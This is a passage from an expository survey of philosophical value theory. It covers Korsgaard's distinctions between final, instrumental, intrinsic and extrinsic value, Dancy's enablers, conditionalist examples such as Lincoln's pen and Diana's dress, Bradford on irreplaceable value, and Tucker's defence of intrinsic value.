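In this sense rational choice "confers" value on ends. The traveller makes her trip to the seaside good by choosing it for sufficient reasons, just as a legislature makes a rule binding by enacting it properly. The last step of the argument leads to morality, because someone who respects everyone's capacity for rational choice has a good will. In the 1983 paper Korsgaard writes that "goodness, as it were, flows into the world from the good will".

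On Korsgaard's account, choosing something isn't always enough to make it good. The miser has chosen money as an end, but she says that he has inverted the values of things, because money is only a means.

Premise 2 is open to question because it requires more than the regress argument for final value does. The conditions of a final good's goodness need not be good themselves. For example, walks are pleasant partly because human bodies need exercise, and this need is just a fact about us. Korsgaard would reply that we can still ask why the things that beings with such needs enjoy are worth pursuing. Much of the disagreement between Korsgaard and her critics is about whether that question requires an answer.

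The move from 4 to 5 is also disputable. Perhaps we regard rationally chosen ends as good because rational people are better at noticing what is good, just as we trust a careful doctor's diagnosis without thinking the doctor caused the disease. Korsgaard admits that it may seem paradoxical to say that things are good because we choose them. Langton objects that this view makes the value of happiness subjective. Erkan reviews this criticism, along with others by Andrea Sangiovanni and Paul Guyer, in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*.

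One can accept that some ends are conditional without accepting Kant's view of their source. Korsgaard finds the same structure in Aristotle, who treats contemplation, the activity of understanding the world, as the unconditional good. In her example, a good doctor may practise medicine for its own sake, but the work is worth doing only because people fall ill. If the only good life were a doctor's, and doctors succeeded in making everyone healthy, there would be nothing left to live for. So Aristotle looks for an activity that would make life worth choosing even if nothing were wrong. Kant could not accept contemplation as the unconditional good, because he thinks our enjoyment of understanding depends on how we are made, just as physical pleasure does.

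Korsgaard later changed her view of the source of value. In 1983 she leaned towards saying that human beings simply have unconditional value. Langton reports that by 1996 she thought we confer value even on ourselves. In *Natural History of the Good Selections*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone, and that it is good because it is good for someone. Her reasons for separating ends from sources do not depend on any one of these views.

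### The four combinations

If the two distinctions are independent, they give four combinations. The table sorts kinds of value rather than things, because one thing, such as sight, can have more than one kind of value.

| | Intrinsic value | Extrinsic value |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | Contentment after a meal, if it is good simply because it is pleasant; a good will, on Korsgaard's 1983 reading of Kant | The happiness of a person with a good will; the mink coat and the enamelled frying pan, if Korsgaard is right |
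| Instrumental value | Disputed. A possible example is the usefulness of a sharp knife | A banknote; a plastic parka |

The good will is a less secure example than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant also ascribes a value "above all price" to all rational beings, including those without a good will. If this were an infinite amount of intrinsic value, any world containing rational beings, including ours, would be as good as a world could be, a conclusion Kant rejected. The encyclopedia therefore takes him to be describing how we ought to treat rational beings, not how much value they add to the world.

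For Moore, nothing has value that is both final and extrinsic. Happiness is probably the best example to raise against him, because hardly anyone doubts that people seek it as an end. He could reply, as with a virtuous person's pleasure, that the whole state is good rather than the happiness alone.

Examples of value that is both instrumental and intrinsic are harder to find. A knife's usefulness depends on its shape and hardness, which are intrinsic properties, but also on the laws of nature and on there being something worth cutting. An exact duplicate could therefore be useless in another world. If intrinsic value must rest on intrinsic properties alone, no instrumental value seems to be intrinsic, though the philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that instrumental value can be.

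Korsgaard's luxurious instruments also raise a problem for the distinction between final and instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a thing can have final value because of its relations, it might have final value because it is a means to something. The cook might value her enamelled pan in its own right because it is so well suited to making omelettes, regardless of how much she values omelettes. The pan's value would then be both final and instrumental, and it would be a mistake to treat the two as opposites, as Korsgaard does when she first draws the distinction.

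## Conditions of value and sources of value

The claim that usefulness is only a condition of the mink coat's value, and not what makes the coat good, relies on a third distinction, between conditional and unconditional value. A thing's value is conditional if the thing has it only when some further condition holds, whether or not that condition is what makes the thing good. Its value is unconditional if the thing would keep it no matter what else changed.

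In her 1983 paper, Korsgaard equates "intrinsic" with "unconditional" and "extrinsic" with "conditioned". These distinctions differ, because a thing's value can depend on something that is not its source. Value that comes from an outside source is conditioned, since it would be lost if the source disappeared, but conditioned value need not come from an outside source.

### What favours and what enables

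Some jokes are funny only when the person they make fun of is in the room. Langton takes this example from the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The person's presence is a condition of the joke being funny, but nobody would call that person the source of its funniness.

Dancy draws the same contrast among reasons. A favourer is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. An enabler is something that must hold for the favourer to count. In *Ethics Without Principles*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Dancy compares favourers to the actors in a theatre and enablers to the backstage staff.

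His main example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is a promise. Say that Ruth has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday:

1. The fact that she promised counts in favour of going.
2. If her friend had got the promise out of her by threats, it would give her no reason to go. So the absence of threats matters.
3. But the absence of threats does not itself count in favour of going. Nobody has threatened Ruth into helping the man across the road either, and that gives her no reason to help him.
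4. Nor do the promise and the absence of threats combine to make a second reason. Ruth has one reason, which is the promise, and the absence of threats enables it to be a reason.

Dancy rejects the view that Ruth's real reason is a longer one, that she promised, without duress, to do something that isn't immoral. He argues that such a description, however many conditions it includes, only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it. This fits how people explain what they do. If someone asked Ruth why she spent Saturday carrying boxes, she would mention the promise but probably not that nobody had threatened her.

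When an enabler is missing, a reason for a conclusion may become a reason against it, rather than just ceasing to be a reason. Dancy gave Marshall the example of a gun found in the butler's cupboard, which is evidence that the butler is guilty. If it looks as though someone meant the gun to be found there, its location becomes evidence that the butler is innocent.

### Whether intrinsic value can be conditional

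Pleasure may work in a similar way. Perhaps it is good because of how it feels, but only if it is not pleasure in someone else's pain. On this view, its value comes entirely from how it feels, which is an intrinsic property.

Whether such value is intrinsic depends on how we read "in virtue of its intrinsic properties alone". The value is intrinsic as well as conditional if the phrase covers only what makes a thing good, but extrinsic if it covers everything the value depends on. Moore's 1922 definition requires the second reading. Dancy (2003) holds in *Are there organic unities?* that even intrinsic value can vary with context, which fits the first reading. The looser definition in *Value Theory* also allows intrinsic value to vary with context, because it equates a state's intrinsic goodness with the share of the world's goodness located in that state, whatever that share depends on.

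The two views give different explanations of a case in which a man enjoys watching a rival suffer. By itself, the rival's pain would be worth −10, and a pleasure of that strength would be worth 3, but we judge the whole situation to be worth −15. For Moore, the parts keep their values of −10 and 3, and the whole has a further value of −8. On Dancy's view, we can say the pleasure itself becomes bad here and is worth −5, just as the gun came to count the other way.

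Dancy's account seems closer to how most people would describe the case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* raises an open question about it. Why is the pleasure bad because of its object, rather than the pain being worse because someone enjoyed it? A pain worth −18 and a pleasure worth 3 would also add up to −15. Moore does not have to choose between these explanations, since he locates the extra badness in the whole.

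Campbell Brown's *Two kinds of holism about values* formalizes the disagreement between Moore and Dancy. The first assumption is, roughly, that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. The second is that a part has the same value in every whole. Together they imply a view that Brown considers absurd, so one of them must be false. Moore rejects the first and Dancy the second. Brown sides with Moore, partly because Dancy's view multiplies values needlessly, and partly because he thinks that unvarying values preserve a necessary connection between values and reasons. Dancy also appeals to a connection of this kind to support his own view, so it probably cannot show which view is right without further argument about what the connection is.

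Ben Bradley's *Is intrinsic value conditional?* (2002) defends Moore on a related point. Bradley uses "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has as an end, so his question is whether *final* value can depend on a thing's relations. Thomas Hurka and Shelly Kagan had both argued that it can, a view called conditionalism. Bradley argues that a follower of Moore can account for their examples, and that some organic unities are a problem for conditionalism. The usual Moorean method of assigning the final value to a larger state can produce the right total, but it doesn't show that the smaller thing has no final value.

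We can therefore sort goods in three separate ways: as final or instrumental, as intrinsic or extrinsic, and as unconditional or conditional.

### Langton on objective value

Langton separates these distinctions from the question of whether a value is objective. She uses a test from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love something because it has value, or whether it has value because they love it. On this test, a value is objective if valuing resembles an umpire calling a player out, which is an attempt to judge correctly what has already happened. It is subjective if valuing resembles a boss telling an employee "You're out!", which makes it true by saying so.

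Extrinsic value can be objective by this standard. A decent person's happiness may be good because she deserves it. Its value then depends on her good will, so it is conditional and extrinsic, but she deserves to be happy whether or not anyone cares. Langton thinks this was Kant's main reason for treating happiness as a conditional good. Korsgaard instead takes him to mean that happiness is good because a person of good will chooses it.

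Intrinsic value can also be subjective, although Moore thought it had to be objective. Langton's counterexample is a person who has value only because she values herself. She could exist alone and still have this value, so it passes Moore's isolation test. The only relation it involves is to herself, so it is not extrinsic. Yet it depends on her attitude, which makes it both conditional and subjective.

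A person who values herself also seems to satisfy Moore's duplicates principle, unlike a vase that is good because people like it, since an exact copy of her would presumably value herself too.

Langton objects that if choosing confers value, then value is subjective. Korsgaard calls a thing "objectively good" if it is good under some condition and that condition is met. Langton replies that if strawberry ice cream is good on condition that she likes it, and she does like it, then it too is objectively good in this sense, and every ordinary subjectivist would turn out to believe in objective value. If happiness is good because someone chooses it, its value fails the *Euthyphro* test, even if we call it objective.

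### Maria von Herbert

Langton presses the objection with the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied Kant's work and wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended badly. In a second letter, in January 1793, she described a "vast emptiness" inside and around her. Nothing attracted her, she found the demands of morality too easy, and she felt almost superfluous. She later took her own life.

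If happiness is good only because people value it, then it has no value for Maria, who does not want it. Langton expects most readers to think that happiness would still be good for her. In the 1990s, Korsgaard came to accept that people confer value even on themselves. This claim has a worse result, because Maria does not value herself. She would therefore have no value, and she would be right to think that she doesn't matter.

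Langton argues that Kant would have told Maria the opposite. He held that human beings have a dignity that nobody's attitude can take away, including their own. As Langton puts it, "The emptiness in her valuing is not an emptiness in her value." Langton therefore uses the case against both Korsgaard's reading of Kant and the view itself. If we confer our own value, that value is conditional on our conferring it, whereas Kant said that the worth of a human being is unconditioned.

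The best Kantian reply questions whether Maria fails to value herself. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) argues that we normally show that we value people by conferring value on the things they choose or care about. Someone who values a friend, for example, treats the friend's plans as worth helping with. In the same way, a person who pursues something just because it matters to her shows that she values herself, even if she does not think well of herself. Erkan likewise takes Korsgaard's claim to be about the form of purposeful action, not about what people consciously believe.

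By this standard, Maria did value herself when she wrote to Kant, even if she believed she was worthless. She wanted an answer, treated wanting it as a reason to write, and acted as though her question deserved a reply.

This reply also avoids an older objection, that whatever gives value to other things need not be valuable itself. Langton mentions the analogy that someone who paints things blue need not be blue. Korsgaard says she no longer needs the general principle that the condition of all value must itself be valuable. She now relies on the narrower claim that conferring value on the objects of one's own interests is a way of valuing oneself.

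A Kantian could add that Maria's value does not depend on her alone. If Korsgaard's argument for respecting everyone's capacity for choice succeeds, other people are committed to valuing Maria even on days when she cannot value herself.

These replies make it much less likely that Maria has no value, but they do not make her value unconditional. Erkan accepts that, on Korsgaard's account, nothing would be objectively valuable for a woman so depressed that she valued nothing, and that a society of only such people would contain no values. Langton considers the suggestion that nobody can fail to value herself, and answers that a condition that is always met is still a condition. This seems right as an objection to calling the resulting value unconditional, but Korsgaard can accept it because she now holds that we should explain value in terms of valuing. The remaining dispute is whether a person's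 worth can depend on anyone's valuing at all.

(There are other ways to keep the Kantian idea that a person's value limits how we may treat her. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, argues that human beings have such a value, but that it is relational and not absolute.)

### What we value things on behalf of

The phrase "for its own sake" is ambiguous. Richard Chappell's *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) discusses mementos, which connect their owners to people they care about. An owner may value this connection in its own right, not as a means to anything else, so Chappell allows that the memento can have final value. He then asks whether the memento is of ultimate concern, meaning that we have reason to act on its behalf.

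A memento has no interests, so it is not of ultimate concern. If a house is on fire, we have reason to save a child for the child's sake. We may also have reason to save a locket, but only for its owner's sake. The locket can still have final value, since its owner may treasure it as more than a means.

Some consequentialists say we should make people better off for the sake of making the world better. On that view, only the world as a whole is of ultimate concern, and each person's well-being matters as a contribution to it. Someone could hold this view and still agree that well-being has final value.

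Chappell considers whether we should also ask if a thing makes the world better when everything else stays the same. Imagine ten people who each have a welfare of 10. An eleventh person with a welfare of 4 has a life worth living, but brings the average down to about 9.5. According to average utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by average welfare, adding this life makes the world worse. The life might therefore seem to have final value without making the world better. Chappell concludes that we don't need the extra question. The life is good in itself in one respect, but it is also below average, which makes it non-instrumentally bad in another respect. We only have to say whether we mean its value in some respect or all things considered.

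### Removing one feature at a time

A man has a recipe book that his grandmother wrote by hand. He treasures it because she wrote it, and he would treasure it even if he never cooked from it again. But he would stop treasuring it if he learned that she had left it to his sister and he had taken it by mistake.

Conditionalists think an object can have final value because of its relations. If they are right, the book's value is final, extrinsic and conditional. That value depends on who wrote the book and who rightfully owns it, but only the authorship makes the book precious. Rightful ownership is an enabler, like the absence of threats in Ruth's case.

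Asking the man whether he would still value the book in other circumstances gives different answers, depending on which feature the question removes:

| Would he still value the book if... | Answer | What the question removes |
|---|---|---|
| he had typed copies of all the recipes? | Yes | A benefit |
| a stranger had written it? | No | The source of its value |
| it rightfully belonged to his sister? | No | A condition that enables the source to count |

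The "yes" shows that he doesn't value the book merely as a way of getting at the recipes. The two "no" answers don't show that he values it as a means. We also can't tell from the answers alone which of the missing features was the source of its value and which was only a condition, so we have to ask him what he treasures about the book. He would say that his grandmother wrote it. He probably wouldn't say that it belongs to him, since that is also true of things he doesn't treasure, such as his toaster.

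## Objects valued for their own sake because of their relations

Conditionalists take cases like the grandmother's recipe book at face value, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. Some objects have final value.
2. Some of these objects have it at least partly because of their history, their rarity or another relation to the world around them.
3. Value that a thing has partly because of its relations is not intrinsic.
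4. So some final value is not intrinsic.

Premise 3 follows from the definition of intrinsic value, so critics have to reject one of the first two. Some deny that the objects in the usual examples have final value, and others say that the value belongs to a fact about the object.

### Pens, dresses and wildernesses

In a 1998 paper, Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared people enslaved in the rebel states free. The pen helped bring about a great good, but nobody needs it for that now. Kagan suggests that its history has given it value as an end, and writes that the world is "richer for the existence of the pen" (quoted in Tucker 2017, *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*). He adds that without this history the pen would probably have no final value.

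*A Distinction in Value* gives further examples, including Napoleon's hat, a gun used at Verdun, and a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales. Each object matters because of its connection with a remarkable person or event. An exact copy of the dress made yesterday would have the same intrinsic nature but no connection with Diana. By the duplicates principle, the special value of the original cannot be intrinsic.

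One might object that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may explain how someone came to care about the dress without being the purpose for which they value it. Similarly, a man may have come to love the sea because his father took him sailing, without loving it as a way of remembering his father.

This reply is more convincing for a wilderness. John O'Neill suggested in 1992 that a wilderness can be valuable for its own sake because humans have left it untouched. People can care about such a place even if they could never visit it, so they need not value it as a means of contact with untouched nature.

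Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen claim that if it is right to value something for its own sake because of its relations, then its value is final but not intrinsic. This is a claim about classification, and they do not try to show that anyone is right to value the things in their examples this way. Someone who doubts that Diana's dress has final value can therefore substitute a better example.

Environmentalists often say that nature has "intrinsic value", usually meaning that it is valuable as more than a means to human ends. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, applies Korsgaard's distinctions to this claim and argues that the phrase exposes environmentalists to objections they could avoid. On Green's view, most value in nature is better understood as objective but extrinsic. For example, a valley might be valuable because it is the last breeding ground of a species.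 That value is extrinsic, since it depends on what has happened to other valleys, but it is objective because it doesn't depend on anyone caring about the species.

However, objective extrinsic value can still be instrumental. A wetland that filters water for a colony of otters has value independent of human interests, but it has this value as a means to the otters' good. Conditionalists need cases like O'Neill's, where the relation makes the place worth protecting without making it useful to anything.

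### Good-making features and what makes them count

Korsgaard had already argued that good ends can get their value from something outside themselves, because people confer value on the things they rationally choose. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept her conclusion but think this argument for it fails. The "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features that make it good or whatever explains why those features make it good.

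They use chess to explain the difference. A bishop's move is legal because it runs along a diagonal and no piece stands in the way. These features of the move and the position make the move legal only because people have adopted certain rules, which are not features of the position.

Value could work the same way. Suppose that crystals are good only because people like them, and that people like them for their shape. A crystal's value then rests on its shape, which is an intrinsic property, even though the shape matters only because of something outside the crystal, namely people's liking for it. An exact duplicate on a planet without people could be just as good, since people here can like crystals of that shape wherever they are. So Moore's opponents can't show that a final value is extrinsic just by showing that it comes from people's preferences.

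Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher who defends a view close to Moore's, objects that even the crystal on the empty planet has the relational property of being something that people here like, and that its value may rest on that property. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that when we act for the sake of a thing, we give its features as our reasons, not our liking for it. Someone campaigning to save a forest, for example, will say that it is ancient; if she said only that she was fond of it, she would seem to be campaigning for herself.

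An example therefore supports conditionalism only if the feature that makes the object good is a relation. The pen and the wilderness meet this condition, since people who want to preserve them mention what Lincoln did with the pen, or that nobody has ever logged the wilderness.

### Rarity

Rarity was one of the first relations that philosophers used in this debate, but it is probably one of the weakest. In 1965 Monroe Beardsley discussed a rare stamp. A famous example of one is the 1918 American stamp whose aeroplane was printed upside down on a single sheet of 100. Such a stamp is valuable because of what other stamps are like, but it doesn't seem to be valuable for the sake of anything else.

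*A Distinction in Value* reports that Beardsley still declined to call the stamp valuable for its own sake. The Post Office could remove its value by printing a few hundred million more copies, without altering the stamp itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this matters only if final value has to depend on what a thing is like in itself, which conditionalists deny.

Zimmerman's doubt is harder to answer. A stamp also has the relational property of helping people communicate, and nobody thinks this makes it good for its own sake, so why should its rarity? Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that the worry is fair but reply that the same question arises about intrinsic properties. An experience may be good for its own sake because it is pleasant, but not because it lasts exactly an hour. Only a substantive theory of what is good could explain why some features count and others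 don't.

Gwen Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* (2023), argues that rarity does not contribute to an object's value for its own sake. Being unique is clearly not enough to make something good. If a machine in a toothbrush factory malfunctioned and produced one brush shaped like a corkscrew, the brush would be unique but worthless. Beardsley and Kagan therefore suggested that rarity adds value only to things that are already valuable.

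Even this weaker claim conflicts with the widely held principle that we have some reason to promote whatever has final value. If being unique makes a good thing better, we should have some reason to make good things unique. Printing more stamps with upside-down aeroplanes wouldn't achieve this, because it would make them common. We could make a Stradivarius violin more distinctive by painting it with green and white stripes, or make one unique by destroying all the others of the about 650 that survive, but nobody has any reason to do either.

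A defender could say that uniqueness adds so little value that we fail to notice the reason it gives us to destroy the other violins. Bradford finds this unsatisfactory because people would go to extraordinary lengths to keep the last violin safe, whereas musicians now take these violins on aeroplanes and in taxis. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 650 violins is worth 100 and that being the only one left would add 5. Destroying 649 would lose 64,900 and gain 5, so the reason to do it would be negligible. But the last violin would be worth only 105, so we would have hardly more reason to protect it than we now have to protect any of the 650.

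Suppose we raise the bonus to 500 to account for this. When only two violins are left, destroying one would lose 100 and gain 500, so we would have a strong reason to do it. Bradford concludes that people who accept the principle about promoting value should give up the idea that uniqueness makes things better.

### Things that nobody can make again

Bradford thinks another feature explains why the last violin would be so precious. There are some properties that nothing can newly acquire. Nobody can make another Stradivarius violin, for example, or another piano that once belonged to the late Glenn Gould. Bradford calls such properties "unreinstantiable" and holds that a thing has irreplaceable value when it is good because of them.

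In *Irreplaceable Value*, Bradford (2024) imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel and the best living architects and painters replace it with something even more impressive. The world may then contain as much artistic value as before, or more. But we would still have reason to mourn the old chapel, because Michelangelo could not have painted any replacement.

This account needs restrictions, because almost everything has a history that nothing else could share. The scratches on a penny result from its unique history, but they don't make it valuable. Bradford therefore requires that the unreinstantiable property help to explain what is good about the thing, and that it be central to the explanation. The dust in a cloud has a long history, but a sunset would be just as beautiful with different dust. By contrast, the patina on an early nineteenth-century chair would be fake if the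 dirt had built up in the last few years.

Bradford also wants to avoid a list of basic goods that needs a new entry for every famous owner. Being antique is one of the things that make a terracotta soldier good. The soldier is antique because it was made during the Qin dynasty, but having been made then is not itself what makes it good. A nineteenth-century thimble is antique for a different historical reason.

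Irreplaceable value varies in amount and in degree. A painting by Monet can have a greater amount of it than one by the American painter Thomas Kinkade. The degree rises as fewer things of the same origin survive. Bradford suggests that it is roughly 1/*n*, where *n* is the number that survive. Losing one violin out of 650 scarcely changes the degree, but losing one of the last two doubles it from 1/2 to 1.

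A higher degree of irreplaceability gives us stronger reasons to protect what is left, but it doesn't add to the amount of good in the world, so it gives nobody a reason to destroy a violin. Bradford admits that we still need an explanation of why irreplaceable value calls for preservation in this way, beyond the obvious point that we can't make more of it.

Bradford's argument counters the conditionalist's examples based on rarity but not those based on history. Being made by Stradivari, for example, is a relation between a violin and its maker that a perfect modern copy lacks. Bradford accepts that extrinsic properties other than uniqueness can give a thing final value.

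### Moving the value to a fact

According to the oldest defence of Moore's view, the history matters but the value does not belong to the object. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that only facts can be good in the basic sense. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any intrinsic value in the case of Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan lies in the fact that the pan plays a certain role in our lives. The pan itself has only derived value, because of its relation to that fact. Zimmerman defends a similar position.

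This treatment apparently applies to every conditionalist example. The signing of the Proclamation is external to the pen, since a duplicate pen could exist without the signing. But the signing is part of the fact that Lincoln signed the Proclamation with this pen. If that fact is good because of what it contains, its value is intrinsic, and premise 1 of the conditionalist argument is false. Kagan himself seems to have thought this move might work.

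Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject the attempt to reduce an object's value to the value of the fact that it exists, because they think the fact's value depends on the object's. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, for example, that is because the wilderness is valuable.

They also doubt that the fact is always valuable. Kant denied that judging a thing beautiful commits anyone to valuing its existence, and Diana's dress may be similar. Someone might think that the dress deserves care and that it would be wrong to cut it up for rags, without thinking that the world is better for containing it. Kagan said the opposite about Lincoln's pen, so conditionalists disagree on this point.

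It is also hard to say which fact is supposed to have the value. It might be good that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that someone has made it. Perhaps its survival isn't good, but its loss would be bad, or bad only if somebody destroyed it deliberately. People who treasure the dress may have no view about which is right.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested a different fact, that the dress belonged to Diana. This avoids the objection that the fact is valuable only because the dress is, since the value of a fact about the dress's owner doesn't obviously derive from the value of the dress. But it is odd to think it was good that this dress belonged to Diana. The oddity is clearer with Lincoln's pen. If he had picked up the pen next to it, nothing important would have gone worse, and people would now treasure that other pen.

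### Why anyone would want to move it

Some motives for reducing the value of objects to the value of facts are practical. Philosophers have a well-developed logic for sentences of the form "it is good that...", and it is easier to add up the values of facts alone than to combine them with the values of people and objects. A more serious motive comes from the idea that to be valuable is to be worth preferring or promoting, which would mean that only facts or states of affairs can be valuable. A person who prefers an apple to an orange prefers eating or having the apple, and we likewise promote situations rather than objects.

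Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that we can respond to value in many ways besides preferring and promoting. We admire a painting, cherish a letter, respect a colleague and protect a forest, and none of these objects is a fact. Someone can think Bartók's fourth string quartet is better than his third without preferring that the fourth exist, or that anyone play it. If these responses are sometimes fitting and we cannot reduce them to preferring and promoting, we have much less reason to say that only facts are valuable.

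The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that only things such as persons, animals and works of art have basic value. On her view, it makes sense to care about a situation only because it makes sense to care about someone or something in it. Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, objects that if the value of Lucy's being pleased were the value of Lucy herself, her value would change with her moods.

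Tucker's main argument for assigning value to facts rather than objects is that we would otherwise count the same value twice. Suppose Linus is good because he is kind. Tucker thinks it must then also be good that Linus is kind, since it would be very strange to affirm the first and deny the second. But if both Linus and the fact are good, there is a valuable fact for every valuable object, and the number of goods in the world doubles. We have to choose between them, and in *From an Axiological Standpoint* (2019) Tucker prefers the fact because it includes the feature that explains its value.

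The first step is plausible for kindness but less so for other cases. The dress may be valuable because it belonged to Diana, even if the fact that it belonged to her isn't good. We can also count two things as good without adding their values together. Followers of Moore have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. The whole should be worth 60, but if we also count each pair of goods as a part, we add another 30, 40 and 50 and get 180. Philosophers deal with this by adding up only the values they call basic. A conditionalist could adopt a similar rule and count the pen or the fact about the pen, but not both.

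### Whether the examples fit the definitions

Tucker also has an objection that doesn't depend on facts. It first appeared in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016), and *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* includes it as a chapter. He argues that conditionalists' own accounts of final value exclude their best-known examples. He finds three such accounts:

- A thing has final value only if its value is not derivative, meaning that it does not have its value because something else has value.
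- A thing has final value only if it merits care for its own sake. Tucker takes this to mean that caring about it is fitting, but not because it is fitting to care about something else.
- A thing has final value only if it contributes directly to the value of the world, and not because something else contributes.

His argument about the pen, using the first account, runs as follows:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because of its instrumental value. (Kagan says that most or all of its final value comes from this.)
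2. The pen has instrumental value because what it helped to bring about is good.
3. If A is because of B, and B is because of C, then A is because of C.
4. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else is good.
5. But then its value is derivative, and on the first account it isn't final.

The argument works the same way for the other two accounts. If it is fitting to care about the pen because emancipation was worth caring about, then it isn't fitting to care about the pen for its own sake in Tucker's sense.

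Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that the dress is valuable just because it belonged to Diana. Ownership isn't a kind of value, so the dress's value might seem not to depend on the value of anything else. Tucker replies that the dress would not have the same value if Diana had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life and actions. He has a point, since Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves write that in these cases one thing's final value comes from the importance of another.

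A conditionalist could weaken the definition and say that value is derivative only if it comes *entirely* from the value of something else. Tucker answers that a knife's usefulness would then count as final value, because it depends on the shape of the blade and the laws of nature as well as on the value of what the knife can do.

Conditionalists can better reply by distinguishing "because of" from "for the sake of". The pen may be valuable because emancipation was a great good, but nobody preserves it in order to serve emancipation, which happened long ago. It isn't useful for that end, and its admirers don't wish it were. On Tenen's account of valuing, they therefore value the pen for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* supports this reply by calling final values "end-point values", because things that have them are not simply conducive to, or necessary for, something else of value.

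But if the pen's final value comes from the value of emancipation, the regress argument's chain of derivative goods doesn't end with the pen. Conditionalists who give this reply can still count the pen as an example of final value, but they have to stop equating final value with non-derivative value.

O'Neill's example of wilderness may avoid the problem, as Tucker concedes. The forest is valuable because human beings haven't touched it, and the value of its being untouched doesn't seem to derive from anything else. Nor does the example depend on rarity, since an untouched forest could be valuable in a world full of them. It is probably the conditionalists' best example. A critic can still argue that the value belongs to a fact about the forest rather than to the forest itself, but must then answer the objection that the fact is good because the forest is.

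### Sentimental value

Tucker thinks that the value of the pen and the dress, like that of the mink coat, is sentimental. A thing has sentimental value for someone if it can arouse that person's feelings, as an old trophy or a photograph might. He thinks the pen seems to have more than sentimental value only because so many people have strong feelings about Lincoln. Final value, by contrast, is supposed to be impartial, so whether a thing has it does not depend on the observer.

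He also accuses conditionalists of moving too easily from what people value to what is valuable. This seems unfair to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who note the difference and say they are discussing what is valuable. The criticism better fits Korsgaard's first statement of the distinction.

Bradford distinguishes things that are irreplaceable to particular people from things that everyone has some reason to preserve, which helps to test the diagnosis. A four-year-old's drawing may be irreplaceable to her parents, but if visitors have any reason to look after it, they have it for the parents' sake. An early volume of Shakespeare's plays seems different, because even people who find Shakespeare dull have some reason to preserve it. "Sentimental value" describes the drawing well. Lincoln's pen seems closer to the Shakespeare volume, because a museum guard who felt nothing about Lincoln would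 still be making a mistake if he let the pen burn when he could easily have saved it. Tucker could reply that the guard should save it for the sake of the people who do care.

### Which kind of value matters more

Kagan, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think some of the examples succeed, and they further conclude that final value is what matters in ethics and that intrinsic value is of little interest. Kagan asks why we should care more about value that rests on intrinsic properties than about value that rests on relations among seventeen things. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker defends intrinsic value as the basic concept of axiology, the study of what is good and how good it is. He argues that a basic concept should matter morally and help define other kinds of value, and he examines three things that "final value" might mean.

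If final value means value that is neither instrumental nor the value of a part in a whole, then it differs from intrinsic value. But this definition also includes being a good tennis player, being a useful sign of something else, and every other kind of value it doesn't exclude. It would also be circular to define instrumental value in terms of final value.

Tucker argues that if final value means value as an end, it is the same as intrinsic value. An end is a goal, and only a state of affairs can be a goal. A person can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but can't aim at Lucy herself. When a state seems good only under some condition, we can include that condition in a larger state. If a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only when it makes them happy, the good state is their happy friendship, which already includes everything that makes it good.

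Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already conceded that objects are not ends in this sense, so they prefer the phrase "value for its own sake". The point about goals also doesn't settle what people act for the sake of. A nurse's goal may be that her patient recovers, but she acts for the sake of the patient.

The remaining possibility is that final value means ultimate value, which doesn't derive from the value of anything else. Tucker grants for the sake of argument that objects can have ultimate value, but claims that it is a different kind from the ultimate value of states. A state's ultimate value is just its intrinsic value, since we can always enlarge the state to include whatever makes it good. An object's ultimate value can depend on its relations, and the right response is to care for and respect the object rather than to produce more of that value.

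Tucker thinks that the value of states is more important than the value of objects, because we don't need to rank objects such as pens and coats as much as we need to compare lives, outcomes and whole worlds, which are made up of states. We can also use the value of states to define instrumental value as the intrinsic value of what a thing causes or prevents.

This is a reasonable case for the importance of intrinsic value in comparing outcomes. However, it doesn't refute the conclusion of the conditionalist argument, because an object whose ultimate value depends on its relations has final value that isn't intrinsic.

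### Two concepts of intrinsic value

Persons are the hardest case for the view that objects matter less than states of affairs, since most people think a child is at least as important as any state of affairs involving the child. Mooreans say that states of affairs, such as states of pleasure, have intrinsic value, while Kantians say that concrete objects such as people do. Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, suggests that this dispute rests on a misunderstanding, because the two groups are using different concepts of intrinsic value. One moral theory can contain both concepts, since they serve different purposes.

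Tucker adopts a version of this proposal. In *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, he describes Moorean value as something that comes in amounts and that we should promote, whereas the worth or dignity of persons has neither feature. Parents who value their daughter want her life to go well and would never do certain things to her, but valuing her gives them no reason to have as many children as possible. Tucker would rather not call dignity a kind of value, but if someone insists that it is, he is willing to split the concept of value in two.

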